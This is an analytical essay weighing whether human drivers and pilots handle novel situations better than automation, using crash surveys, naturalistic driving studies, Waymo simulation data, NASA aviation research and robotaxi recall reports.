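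Turning left past a queue is an everyday situation, so this crash belongs in the routine cell even if neither driver did anything wrong. The choice between 50 and 94 percent therefore affects the estimate of how much routine harm a machine could remove, not the total. Shetty and colleagues doubt that better sensors alone would solve the problem. In their model, an automated car without a data link to other vehicles or the roadside would have to wait more than three minutes to make this turn as safely as a person.

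The point about software errors is also sound, but the machine's own crash rate already includes any crashes they cause.

### Where and when people crash

The survey's lesser-known tables are more useful here than the 94 percent figure because they describe the circumstances of the crashes. The critical event was a vehicle turning or crossing at an intersection in 36 percent of crashes, a stopped vehicle ahead in 12 percent, and a vehicle traveling the same way in the same lane in 5 percent. About 74 percent of the crashes happened in clear weather and 71 percent in daylight.

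Two other large groups of crashes are harder to interpret because their labels describe where the vehicle went but not what the driver encountered. Vehicles ran off the edge of the road in 22 percent of crashes and crossed a lane line in 11 percent. Most of these drivers were probably dealing with an ordinary bend or straight road, but a few may have swerved around something unusual.

Risk also varies greatly within routine driving. Shetty and colleagues estimated human crash risk on a 12-mile stretch of the Pacific Coast Highway in Torrance, California. About one left turn in 1.3 million led to a crash, making left turns 26 times as risky as lane changes. Left turns at the worst intersection were roughly a hundred times as risky as those at the safest. Rh can therefore differ greatly between two routes with equally few novel events.

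### Video evidence and a forecast

Cameras in cars record what the driver was doing, which researchers at crash scenes otherwise have to reconstruct. *Driver Crash Risk Factors and Prevalence Evaluation Using Naturalistic Driving Data* (Dingus, Guo and colleagues, 2016) used recordings of more than 3,500 volunteers who drove about 35 million miles in their own cars between 2010 and 2013. It compared 905 crashes that caused injury or damage with nearly 20,000 short samples of normal driving.

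Almost 88 percent of the crashes involved driver error, impairment, fatigue or distraction. Distraction was present in about 68 percent, but it didn't necessarily cause all of those crashes, because the volunteers were also distracted in about 52 percent of the samples of normal driving. Allowing for this, the study estimated that 36 percent of crashes would not happen if drivers were never distracted.

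This is stronger evidence than the 94 percent figure because the normal samples show how often people do the same things without crashing. It also supports the survey's general findings with a different method and a later group of drivers. However, the volunteers knew about the cameras and may have driven more carefully because of them.

In *What Humanlike Errors Do Autonomous Vehicles Need to Avoid to Maximize Safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimated how many human crashes automation would prevent. They reclassified the driver errors in the crashes from NHTSA's survey. They assumed that if every car drove itself and its sensors always worked, automation would prevent the crashes due only to errors in sensing and perceiving (24 percent of the total) and those in which a driver was drunk, ill or asleep (another 10 percent).

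The remaining two thirds or so of crashes might still happen unless designers also programmed the cars to avoid other human errors. Bad planning and decisions, including speeding and illegal maneuvers, played a part in about 40 percent of all crashes.

The one-third figure is based on the assumption that a driverless car might speed or follow too closely, as people do. It is a useful warning to designers, especially those tempted to let passengers choose faster driving, but it isn't a limit on what the technology can do. Waymo's reported rates, given earlier, amount to 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

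### Whether familiar roads are the problem

The idea that people crash mostly on roads they know should be tested separately. NHTSA's researchers recorded whether drivers were unfamiliar with the road, and unfamiliarity appears in two of the four cases that the 2008 report describes at length. In one, a woman driving home from work by a route she seldom took passed a stop sign completely covered by leaves and branches and hit the side of an SUV. The agency chose the four cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often unfamiliarity is a factor in crashes.

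Most driving happens close to home, and most crashes may well happen there too, as people often say. Suppose 60 percent of crashes happen within ten miles of home. If people also do 60 percent of their driving there, a mile near home is as risky as a mile farther away. If they do only half of their driving there, it is 1.5 times as risky.

In *The Close to Home Effect in Road Crashes* (2017), Burdett, Starkey and Charlton compared New Zealand crash records with survey data on how far from home people drive. They found that crashes were over-represented near home even after accounting for how much people drive there. Familiarity might be the reason. In *Route Familiarity Breeds Inattention* (2013), Yanko and Spalek had people drive in a simulator, and those who had learned the route reacted more slowly to sudden events than those new to it.

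Roads near home differ from other roads in more than how well drivers know them. Many trips begin and end on town streets with parked cars, junctions and people on foot, where a visitor would also face more hazards per mile than on a highway. Adjusting for distance driven doesn't remove this difference. To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers would have to compare locals and visitors on the same roads at the same times.

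Crashes near home may also be less severe. Koopman cites 2019 figures of 0.86 deaths per 100 million miles on urban roads and 1.65 on rural roads. If drivers have many minor crashes in town and a few severe ones on distant country roads, the share of crashes that happen near home will overstate the share of harm done there.

The evidence that familiarity itself makes people crash is suggestive but fairly weak. The comparison with machines doesn't depend on it, because a situation can be routine even on a road the driver doesn't know. A tourist who runs a red light in a strange town, or hits a line of stopped cars on an unknown highway, has failed in a routine situation. The total harm is also the same whether crashes happen near home because of inattention or because people do most of their driving there.

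### Counting the unusual crashes

We can also estimate the split between routine and unusual crashes by counting those that involved something out of the ordinary. Several of the critical events in NHTSA's survey are likely candidates.

| Critical event | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control because of poor road conditions | 2.0% |
| An object or animal | 1.4% |
| Loss of control because of a vehicle problem | 1.2% |
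| A vehicle coming the other way, in the driver's lane or moving into it | 0.4% |
| Everything that the researchers labeled "other" or "unknown" | 2.8% |

The first four rows add up to about 5 percent, and the last brings the total to just under 8 percent. The table has no row for extreme weather, but snow or sleet was falling in 2.7 percent of the crashes, and another 1.5 percent happened in other weather that was not clear, cloudy or rainy. Adding both to the total gives about 12 percent. This count is generous because it treats every snowfall as novel, and some of the crashes in snow are probably already in the first row.

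This estimate covers crashes serious enough to need an ambulance and a tow truck. It doesn't measure the share of deaths, which could be higher if unusual events are more violent. Wrong-way driving is an obvious concern because it can cause head-on crashes at highway speed and often happens at night, which the survey only partly covered.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, has published separate death counts for two of these events. *Fatal Wrong-Way Crashes on Divided Highways* (2021) reported about 500 deaths a year from wrong-way driving on those roads between 2015 and 2018. *The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris* (Tefft, 2016) found a little over 500 deaths in the four years from 2011 to 2014. Together, the two events account for about 630 deaths a year, or less than 2 percent of the national toll in those years. Including animals, vehicle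 failures and severe weather would raise the figure, but they would have to kill many times as many people as wrong-way driving and debris combined for all these events to account for most deaths.

These labels are all rough substitutes for novelty, and some cover events that are routine for the driver. Someone who commutes through woods in Pennsylvania may see deer beside the road every week, and a driver in Minnesota has months of practice on snow each winter. Bald tires are an odd case, because the driver may have used them for months before they slip on a wet day.

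Other labels hide novel situations. The woman who drove past the covered stop sign faced something most people rarely see, but her critical event was "passing through intersection", so her crash counts among the 36 percent that look most ordinary. Such labels would also hide new combinations of ordinary things, such as the worker holding up a loose pole with a stop sign on it. The published tables don't show how many such crashes there are.

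The 12 percent is therefore not a strict upper limit. To get one, researchers could take a random sample of the survey's case files, which include photographs, diagrams and written accounts, and have people who do not know the critical reason sort each scene by how often drivers meet it.

### How far routine failure dominates

The records strongly support the view that most of the harm human drivers cause happens in routine situations. A reasonable estimate is that routine situations account for around 90 percent of crashes serious enough to need an ambulance, and novel situations missing from the records would have to be very common to bring that share below half. The evidence on deaths supports the same conclusion but is less complete. Nearly all these figures leave out crashes that people don't report to the police. Many of those are probably minor bumps in parking lots and slow traffic,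 so including them would raise the routine share of crashes but add little harm.

Even if routine failures cause 90 percent of human crashes, a machine could still do more damage than people. In the earlier worked example, people had 3.5 routine injury crashes per million miles and a 1 percent chance of crashing in each novel event. If routine failures cause 95 percent of human crashes, novel events cause about 0.18 crashes per million miles, which implies 18 such events. If routine failures cause 88 percent, novel events cause about 0.48 crashes, which implies 48 events. The break-even frequency in that example was 33 events per million miles, so the machine does less damage than people in the first case and more in the second.

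The range is this wide because crash records contain only the events that people failed to handle. A small number of crashes in novel situations could mean that such situations are rare, which would favor the machine. It could also mean that they are fairly common and people nearly always cope. In that case, a machine that copes less well could lose its whole advantage.

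## Measuring the harm that human adaptability prevents

A crash often leaves a police report or an insurance claim, but a driver who avoids one usually leaves no record. To count averted crashes, researchers have to estimate what would have happened if the driver had done nothing, or if a machine had been driving. Only the second comparison shows what we would lose by removing the human, but most of the data relate to the first.

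Even though airliners carry flight recorders, the aviation industry collects very little data on the behaviour behind routine successes, while it collects large volumes on errors and failures, according to the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart et al., 2019). Pilots and air traffic controllers described a culture that discourages them from reporting a good recovery, because adapting to disturbances is part of the job.

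Total crash rates already reflect averted crashes, but we need to count the averted crashes to separate f, the frequency of novel events, from Nh, the harm people do in each one.

### Near-crashes in instrumented cars

Cameras in cars can record some of the moments when drivers avoid a crash. Researchers at VTTI, the Virginia Tech institute that ran the 100-Car study, found 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes (about 11 for every crash) and 8,295 milder incidents in the study's recordings.

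*Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) defines a near-crash as an event in which the recorded driver or anyone else involved has to brake, steer or accelerate close to the limits of the vehicle to avoid a crash. If we take the definition at face value, people avoided 11 of every 12 crashes that were about to happen.

Guo and colleagues also recorded whether the driver reacted at all. The last column below follows from their counts.

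| | Crashes | Near-crashes | Share that ended in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver reacted | 45 | 723 | 6% |
| Driver did not react | 23 | 37 | 38% |

The contrast is sharper when the danger was a vehicle ahead. Of the 382 drivers who reacted, 5 crashed. All 9 who did not react crashed. (Lee and colleagues' lower figure comes from a slightly different count of rear-end crashes in the same recordings.)

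These figures exaggerate how much reacting helps, because the definition of a near-crash almost guarantees the result. A driver who does nothing can appear in the near-crash column only if someone else avoids the crash. Even so, the figures suggest that people who notice a hazard in time usually deal with it, and that human drivers typically fail because they don't notice the hazard.

Human drivers should not be credited with 11 saves per crash, because they cause many of their own near-crashes. The driver was distracted in many of them, and a machine that had been watching the road might not have needed a last-second rescue. Counting near-crashes as evidence of skill would also favor the most dangerous drivers. Guo and colleagues found that each additional near-crash in a driver's record was associated with a 23 percent higher crash frequency. At that rate, a driver with five more near-crashes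 than another would crash nearly three times as often.

The ratio also misses the best human driving. Koopman slowed down because a dog in the road looked wrong, and he avoided the hazard long before he would have needed a rapid maneuver, so no near-crash count would include the event.

Guo and colleagues found that the ratio of near-crashes to crashes changed with traffic density, road shape and surface condition. They found no significant change with weather, lighting or the driver's age or gender. An analyst therefore can't estimate the number of near-crashes in one kind of situation by multiplying the number of crashes there by 11.

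Researchers still disagree about how well near-crashes represent crash risk. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* warns that how researchers select near-crashes can bias results, and reports a severe discrepancy in the 100-Car study's rear-striking near-crashes. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* is more favorable, at least for events of high or moderate severity. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) describes the view that near-crashes should be judged by whether they lead to the same conclusions as crashes for a given purpose.

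Sorting near-crashes by scene, using the same rule as for crashes, would help the comparison with machines most. Suppose a study records 100 crashes and 1,100 near-crashes, and 10 of the crashes and 330 of the near-crashes happen in novel situations. Crashes would then make up 3 percent of the recorded events in novel situations (10 of 340) and about 10 percent of those in routine ones (90 of 860). That would be good evidence that people handle surprises well. If only 50 of the near-crashes were novel, the figures would be 17 and 8 percent, which would be evidence that people handle surprises poorly.

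The 100-Car study is too small for a rough estimate, since a tenth of its crashes is about seven. The later study by Dingus, Guo and colleagues recorded 905 crashes, so a tenth would be about 90, which is enough.

### Simulating what the car would have done

Test vehicles with a safety driver allow a more direct comparison. When the safety driver takes over, engineers can simulate what the car's software would have done from that moment and see whether the car would have hit something. This gives the comparison we need, between a person and a machine rather than between a person and no driver at all.

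*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel. It uses simulation to estimate what would have happened if the operators had not taken over. Each simulation started with the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data, and used the software version the car was running at the time. It then checked whether the car's simulated path overlapped with anyone else's recorded path.

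An overlap did not always mean a crash, because other road users might have reacted differently. For example, the car might brake for a pedestrian who does not intend to cross, and the operator might take over and drive on. In the simulation the car keeps braking, and the vehicle behind, which never had to slow down in reality, appears to drive into it. In such cases the Waymo team replaced the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision. If the model still produced contact, they estimated its severity from the speed and angle of impact.

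The team counted 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated, over driving that included 65,000 miles without an operator. The operators prevented 27 of the 47, or 57 percent. That is lower than the simulated share of 62 percent because in two of the 29 simulated cases, the car still hit or was hit by something after the operator took over, though less hard than in the simulation.

Most of these contacts were minor. The team expected no injury in 16 of the 29 simulated cases, including two in which a pedestrian or cyclist bumped into a stationary car. Five of the simulated contacts would probably have set off an airbag. None of the 47 contacts, real or simulated, was likely to cause severe injuries, but 6.1 million miles is too little driving to say much about severe crashes.

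Nearly all the contacts involved a mistake by another road user. In the simulated head-on crash, a car came the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. The software braked to a full stop, and the other car, whose driver the team assumed was impaired or exhausted, hit it at 29 miles an hour. In four other cases, a driver tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn with its signal on. The operator took over each time, but in the simulation the Waymo car continued its turn and the two collided.

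The 57 percent figure doesn't show how much an ordinary driver would add. Waymo chose its operators for their good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. Their only task was to watch for hazards. Schwall and colleagues warn that such people can be expected to avoid collisions better than someone who is also driving the car. The figure also leaves out the crashes these operators might have caused if they had driven all 6.1 million miles themselves.

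The simulations are uncertain because the model gave each road user a single predictable response, although a real driver might have been distracted or unusually quick to react. The simulations might therefore include some crashes that would not have happened and miss others that would have.

These results describe software from 2019, and Waymo has since removed the operators from its taxis. The method is still valuable, partly because it avoids counting every takeover as a prevented crash, which would have overstated the operators' contribution about a thousandfold. In a less prominent result, the simulation showed no contact in more than 99.9 percent of the cases in which the automated mode ended, for whatever reason. The 29 simulated contacts therefore came from at least 29,000 cases.

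### Sudden hazards and slow oddities

Experiments can test the premise that people handle surprises well. Researchers typically put people in a simulator or on a test track, send an obstacle into their path and measure how they respond. Textbook reaction times for braking are about 0.7 seconds for a driver who is waiting for a signal and about 1.5 seconds for one surprised by something moving into the road. Waymo's model of human reactions may explain the difference. In the model, the response starts when events depart from what the driver expected, and a driver on a quiet road expects nothing to happen.

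Suppose a stationary obstacle appears two seconds ahead of a car traveling at 60 miles an hour. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers 132 of the 176 feet before braking, and then hits the obstacle at about 52 miles an hour, assuming firm braking on a dry road. A driver who reacted in half a second would hit it at about 29 miles an hour. A machine could react that fast, but only if it recognised the obstacle at once.

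Surprised drivers also tend to brake when steering would work better. At 60 miles an hour, stopping takes about 170 feet after the driver reacts, while a moderate swerve of six and a half feet to one side takes about 125. At 30 miles an hour, stopping takes less distance than swerving, 43 feet compared with 62. Braking is therefore a sensible habit in town but can fail on a fast road. Braking straight ahead does at least keep the driver from swerving into oncoming traffic.

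Drivers occasionally press the accelerator instead of the brake, and may press harder as the car surges forward. These pedal errors are too rare to measure in an experiment with a few dozen people, so most evidence about them comes from crash records.

The experiments probably overstate how well people respond to hazards. Volunteers know that someone is studying them, so they pay attention, and only the first hazard is a real surprise. Yanko and Spalek's simulator results on familiar routes suggest that the same volunteers would do worse on their own commutes.

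So the premise is weak for emergencies that last a second or two, but much stronger for strange situations that develop slowly. The teenager in Ed Olson's example can reason through a strange scene, but reasoning takes time. The driver in Cambridge who wonders whether the stopped car ahead is helping a frail resident has a minute to think. A driver who comes upon a flooded underpass also has time to stop, watch what other cars do and turn around. Remote assistance has the same limit in short emergencies, because nobody at a distance can answer a query within a second.

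An analyst should therefore record how much time each novel event gives the driver to react. Suppose people crash in 8 percent of sudden novel events and 0.2 percent of slow ones. If one event in ten is sudden, they crash in about 1 percent overall, as in the earlier worked example. If half are sudden, they crash in about 4 percent. The human advantage depends on this mix, which could differ widely between a fast rural road and a crowded city street.

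### NASA's count of pilot interventions

Commercial aviation is the only field in which researchers have tried to measure on a large scale how often people prevent harm. In 2016 Uber, then planning flying taxis, noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want full autonomy as quickly as possible. The "94 percent" argument for driverless cars uses the same reasoning.

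*Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019) estimates how many times pilots manage a malfunction for each accident involving human error. Jets worldwide made 244 million departures between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. Earlier research had implicated human error in 70 to 80 percent of accidents, and 80 percent of 388 is about 310. Pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20 percent of normal flights, which would be 48.8 million flights. That would be more than 157,000 interventions for every accident that human error contributed to.

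Holbrook's team later repeated the figure in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association, a union that campaigns against smaller crews. The team calls it a "thought exercise" and concludes that "pilots cause safety every day".

The calculation is a good correction to Uber's argument because it shows how much accident records leave out, but an intervention doesn't necessarily avert an accident. The 20 percent comes from *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a report by a working group from industry and the FAA, the American aviation regulator. Observers on ordinary flights had recorded a malfunction as a "threat", meaning something the crew had to deal with. The group says that most malfunctions don't lead to accidents or incidents, and that redundant equipment or written procedures handle most types of failure.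 A pilot who works through a checklist for a faulty pump has intervened, but the aircraft might have landed safely anyway.

The same report found that malfunctions were a factor in only 15 percent of the accidents it reviewed. If 20 percent of normal flights have a malfunction, malfunctions are no more common in accidents than in ordinary flying, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Either most malfunctions are harmless or pilots handle them very well. The same ambiguity applies to novel situations on the road.

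The number of accidents averted depends on how many malfunctions would have led to accidents without the pilots, and the calculation does not estimate this.

| Share of malfunctions that would have caused an accident without pilots | Accidents averted in ten years | Averted per human-error accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 16 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 1 |
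| 1 in 1,000,000 | 49 | 0.16 |

The ratio is therefore best read as a threshold. Pilots prevent more accidents than they contribute to if more than one malfunction in 157,000 would have caused an accident without a pilot. That is very likely true of today's airliners, whose designers rely on pilots to deal with failures. But the table compares having pilots with having nothing in their place. Automation built to replace them would handle some of the same malfunctions, and the calculation can't show how many.

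The inputs are also rough. The 80 percent is the top of a range for civil and military aviation, and Holbrook did not calculate it from these 388 accidents. The 20 percent comes from observations of flights at participating airlines, and the calculation applies it to every jet in the world.

The working group's report gives better evidence of what pilots add, because it describes emergencies for which no checklist existed or in which several applied at once. In 2010, an engine burst on a Qantas A380 in flight. In 2009, a US Airways jet lost thrust in both engines after hitting birds, and its captain chose to land on the Hudson River rather than try for an airport. Investigators concluded that this choice gave the best chance of survival. These situations were novel in the strict sense, but they left time to think. Even the US Airways flight lasted about three and a half minutes after the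 bird strike.

But investigators found that automation also helped in that case, through the aircraft's built-in protection against flying at too steep an angle. The report also found manual handling errors in more than 60 percent of the accidents it reviewed, and overconfidence in automated systems in roughly a quarter. People contribute to accidents in the cockpit as well, though the best pilots have saved flights in situations that no procedure covered.

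Holbrook and colleagues also looked for successes by asking 21 airline pilots to describe a specific unexpected event from routine flying. Many of the answers described acting before anything went wrong, a skill that near-crash counts miss. For example, pilots worked out whether they had enough time for a task or prepared a second plan in case the aircraft ahead did not clear the runway.

The team also looked for such early action in recordings of 1,000 flights, half of which had been going too fast as they descended through 1,000 feet. They used an algorithm to learn which patterns tended to come before the excess speed, then searched the other 500 flights for the same patterns. In some of those flights, the pilot had dealt with the problem early, for example by slowing the descent.

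Researchers could apply this approach to cars by looking for drives that were developing like the ones that end in a crash, then checking what the driver did to change the outcome. This would still overcount, since going too fast at 1,000 feet is far from an accident, but it would include drivers who slow down early.

### Flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, and perhaps later having only one pilot for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into both ideas and concluded that with current cockpits, and within the limits of the research, "an equivalent level of safety" to two-pilot flying "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), the agency needs further research and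 new technology before it can recommend single-pilot flying on large airliners.

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives the details of the proposal for the cruise. A pilot sitting alongside a colleague can notice sweating, a change of color or illogical commands. In one simulation study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect that the other pilot was incapacitated. The sensors the researchers examined are slower or less accurate, especially when the incapacity is partial. A sleeping pilot can also need up to 35 minutes after waking to think clearly, which is a long time if an engine has failed.

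Rutten and colleagues also worried about the loss of cross-checks, in which each pilot catches the other's mistakes. The researchers found no technology or procedure that makes up for a lone pilot having to check their own work. Going to the toilet also becomes a safety problem when the only other pilot is still drowsy.

In the simulator experiments, crews reported difficulty coming together as a team after an interrupted rest period, but the researchers saw no effect of sleepiness on performance. The experiments had few participants. The researchers also could not estimate how much some planned systems would help, because manufacturers had not given them the details. The conclusion is only that equal safety has not been shown, not that flying with one pilot is more dangerous.

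EASA's conclusion also rests on comparing one pilot with two, not people with machines. Several of the hazards, including sleep, illness and toilet breaks, come from relying on a single human and would not exist in an aircraft with no pilots. The conclusion therefore supports keeping a second person to back up the first more than it supports the claim that people handle surprises better than automation.

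### Why the frequencies can reverse the answer

Base rates provide the stronger case for keeping people in the cockpit. By Holbrook's figures, human error contributed to about 1.27 accidents per million flights, and even perfect automation could prevent no more of these accidents than that. But pilots dealt with malfunctions on about 200,000 of every million flights.

In the worked example for cars, the machine could crash in an extra 9 percent of novel events, compared with people, and still break even. To calculate the same allowance for an airliner, we divide the number of accidents a machine could prevent by the number of events it would have to handle.

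| | Harm the machine could remove | Events to handle | Extra failures it can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, worked example | 3 injury crashes per million miles | 33 per million miles | 1 in 11 |
| Airliner, all malfunctions | 1.27 accidents per million flights | 200,000 per million flights | 1 in 157,000 |
| Airliner, if 1 malfunction in 1,000 needs human judgement | 1.27 accidents per million flights | 200 per million flights | 1 in 157 |

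The middle row is too strict, because automation could surely manage many simple faults as well as a pilot does. The last row allows for this by assuming that only one malfunction in 1,000 requires judgement, though that figure is invented. Even so, the machine in the cockpit could be allowed far fewer extra failures than the machine in the car. The difference between miles and flights doesn't affect the comparison, because each row uses the same unit for harm and for events. The calculation assumes that the accidents a machine causes are about as severe as those it prevents.

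The allowance for the airliner is probably still too generous. Some of the 310 accidents happened because pilots mishandled an unusual event that automation might also have mishandled. Removing those accidents from the first column would leave even less routine harm for a machine to prevent.

Two differences between flying and driving explain most of this result. Airlines select their pilots, train them repeatedly, limit their hours and put two of them in each cockpit, so there is little routine error left to remove. Anyone with a license can drive alone and tired, and some people drive after drinking. The second difference is that a car can usually slow down and stop when its automation can't handle a situation, which may block traffic or even cause a crash but often does no harm. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, so the same failure is much more likely to be fatal.

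The same automation could therefore be right for a car and wrong for an airliner, even if people were equally good at handling surprises in both. Either answer could change, since automated cars could lose their advantage in a district with many novel events, and better automation could eventually make pilots unnecessary. A wrong choice would be harder to detect in aviation. Holbrook notes that when fatal accidents occur about once in ten million flights, the effect of a safety measure can take up to six years to show in the statistics. A modest loss of safety from removing pilots could go unnoticed for just as long.

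## What driverless cars have done in unusual situations

Driverless cars have met many of the situations people worry about, including floods, closed roads and a city without power. Recall reports and federal investigations describe what the cars did and are the best public evidence about Nm, the harm a machine does per novel event. But they seldom record how many similar events the cars handled well.

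The harm in these incidents ranges from a death to a blocked lane, so injuries, near misses and obstructions need to be considered separately.

### Deaths and injuries

On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. Federal investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings. They had also programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to stop the car reacting to false alarms.

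An operator sat behind the wheel to catch such errors, but was watching a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber suspended its tests, and later removed the delay and put two people in each test car.

People often cross roads away from crossings, so this was a routine situation that the software handled badly. The operator failed in an ordinary human way, by getting distracted on a quiet road. Supervision can work much better. Waymo's trained and monitored operators prevented more than half of the contacts that Schwall and colleagues counted in 2019. But watching a car that nearly always drives well is dull, which makes it hard to stay attentive.

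Cars on sale today have the same weakness. Barmann (2026) reports in *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* that a Tesla, apparently in "Full Self-Driving" mode, struck and killed a 71-year-old pedestrian in California in October 2026. Despite its name, that system requires constant human supervision, so the death does not count in driverless cars' record.

In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi that had no one inside supervising it. The robotaxi, which belonged to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

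A human driver might also have hit her, because she landed in front of the car with almost no warning. But few people would drive on after hitting someone without first finding out where that person was. The machine's extra harm (Nm − Nh in the break-even formula) came mainly from the dragging.

A similar event happened in Dallas in August 2026. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), police said that a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. Being involved in a fatal crash is different from causing one. Both events count as novel because very few drivers ever have a person thrown at their car.

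*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions another crash that federal investigators are examining, in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone. The Santa Monica Daily Press, citing the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that the car was traveling at 17 miles an hour when it braked. The student fell, walked to the curb and reported minor injuries. Children near a school are a routine hazard, so this crash is weak evidence of how machines cope with unusual events.

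### Stopped school buses

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the school bus failures described earlier. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software that used a new method to predict what other road users would do. A car running this software could stop for a school bus, calculate that it was in the bus's way, and drive on while the stop arm was still out. In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then went past the bus.

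Earlier software had the same feature for priority vehicles but did not cause this behavior. An update therefore made the cars fail in a routine situation, and more experience with school buses might not have prevented the failure.

Waymo reported no collisions when its cars passed stopped school buses, but at least one pass came close to harming a child. School Bus Fleet describes a report from the Austin school district in which a Waymo drove past a stopped bus "moments after" a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

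Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and November 17. In a letter on November 5, it assured the district that updates were in place, but the district counted five more violations after that. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet. A delayed installation can't explain the passes in 2026, including one on January 14 that the NTSB is investigating and one on March 25 that Audacy reported. The January 12 pass is weaker evidence that the fix failed because it followed a remote agent's wrong answer.

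The available figures allow a rough estimate of how often the cars failed. In addition to the 19 passes already mentioned in Texas, School Bus Fleet reports at least six in Atlanta, found by a television investigation. If Waymo's "thousands" of school bus encounters a week means 2,000, a low reading, the cars had about 30,000 encounters in the first 15 weeks of the school year. That would be one known violation per 1,200 encounters. The true rate could be several times higher or lower, because nobody records every violation and "thousands" is vague.

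There is no comparable figure for human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall report does not give the rate. Five human drivers passed the bus in Austin on January 12, which suggests that people often fail to stop, but the NTSB's account does not count the drivers who stopped.

Comparing illegal passes by human drivers and driverless cars requires knowing how often each encountered a stopped school bus. Suppose cameras on a district's buses record 5,000 illegal passes by human drivers in a year and 20 by driverless cars. If human drivers encountered a stopped bus a million times and driverless cars 2,000 times, human drivers passed illegally in 0.5 percent of encounters and driverless cars in 1 percent. Driverless cars would be twice as likely to pass illegally, despite committing far fewer violations.

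### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The fault was in the software, which on faster roads could respond to a possible flood by slowing without stopping.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, it also began keeping its cars away from places and weather where they were likely to meet floods on fast roads. This interim remedy reduces f, the number of novel events the cars meet, but leaves Nm unchanged. Human drivers could take the same sensible precaution by staying home in a storm. But the restriction narrows the cars' operating conditions, so an analyst should remove the same storms from the human benchmark.

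The incident involved one empty car, and the recall report mentions no injuries. It also doesn't include how many flooded roads the cars had met before, or how often they stopped. People drive into floodwater too, so Nh for floods isn't zero.

### Closed lanes and construction zones

Road closures caused problems more often than floods did. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its information about closures. On May 18, seven more cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones.

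The recall report gives two causes, which could occur together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. By the end of June it had installed software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it might be in one.

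The problem returned in the fall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Around that time, a Waymo also tried to use the shoulder to overtake police cars that were driving across a freeway's lanes to slow all the traffic. California's motor vehicle department banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

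Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, but this is only mildly reassuring because the two recalls include just 24 dated events. If each had a 3 percent chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about an even chance of seeing none. Construction workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed, so even a small chance of a collision means a lot of expected harm.

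The incidents were rare per mile. In February 2026, Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week. At that pace they would have covered about 23 million miles between October 1 and November 9, which gives roughly one closed-lane incident per two million miles. The fleet had grown since February, so the true rate per mile was probably lower. But most of those miles were on city streets, and the rate per closed freeway lane encountered could be very high. We need that second rate for Nm, and calculating it would require a count of the closures that the cars obeyed.

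Waymo filed its other November recall because its cars sometimes failed to stay stopped when police officers directing traffic by hand signaled them to. According to a report cited in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the company had already installed an update for this problem but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

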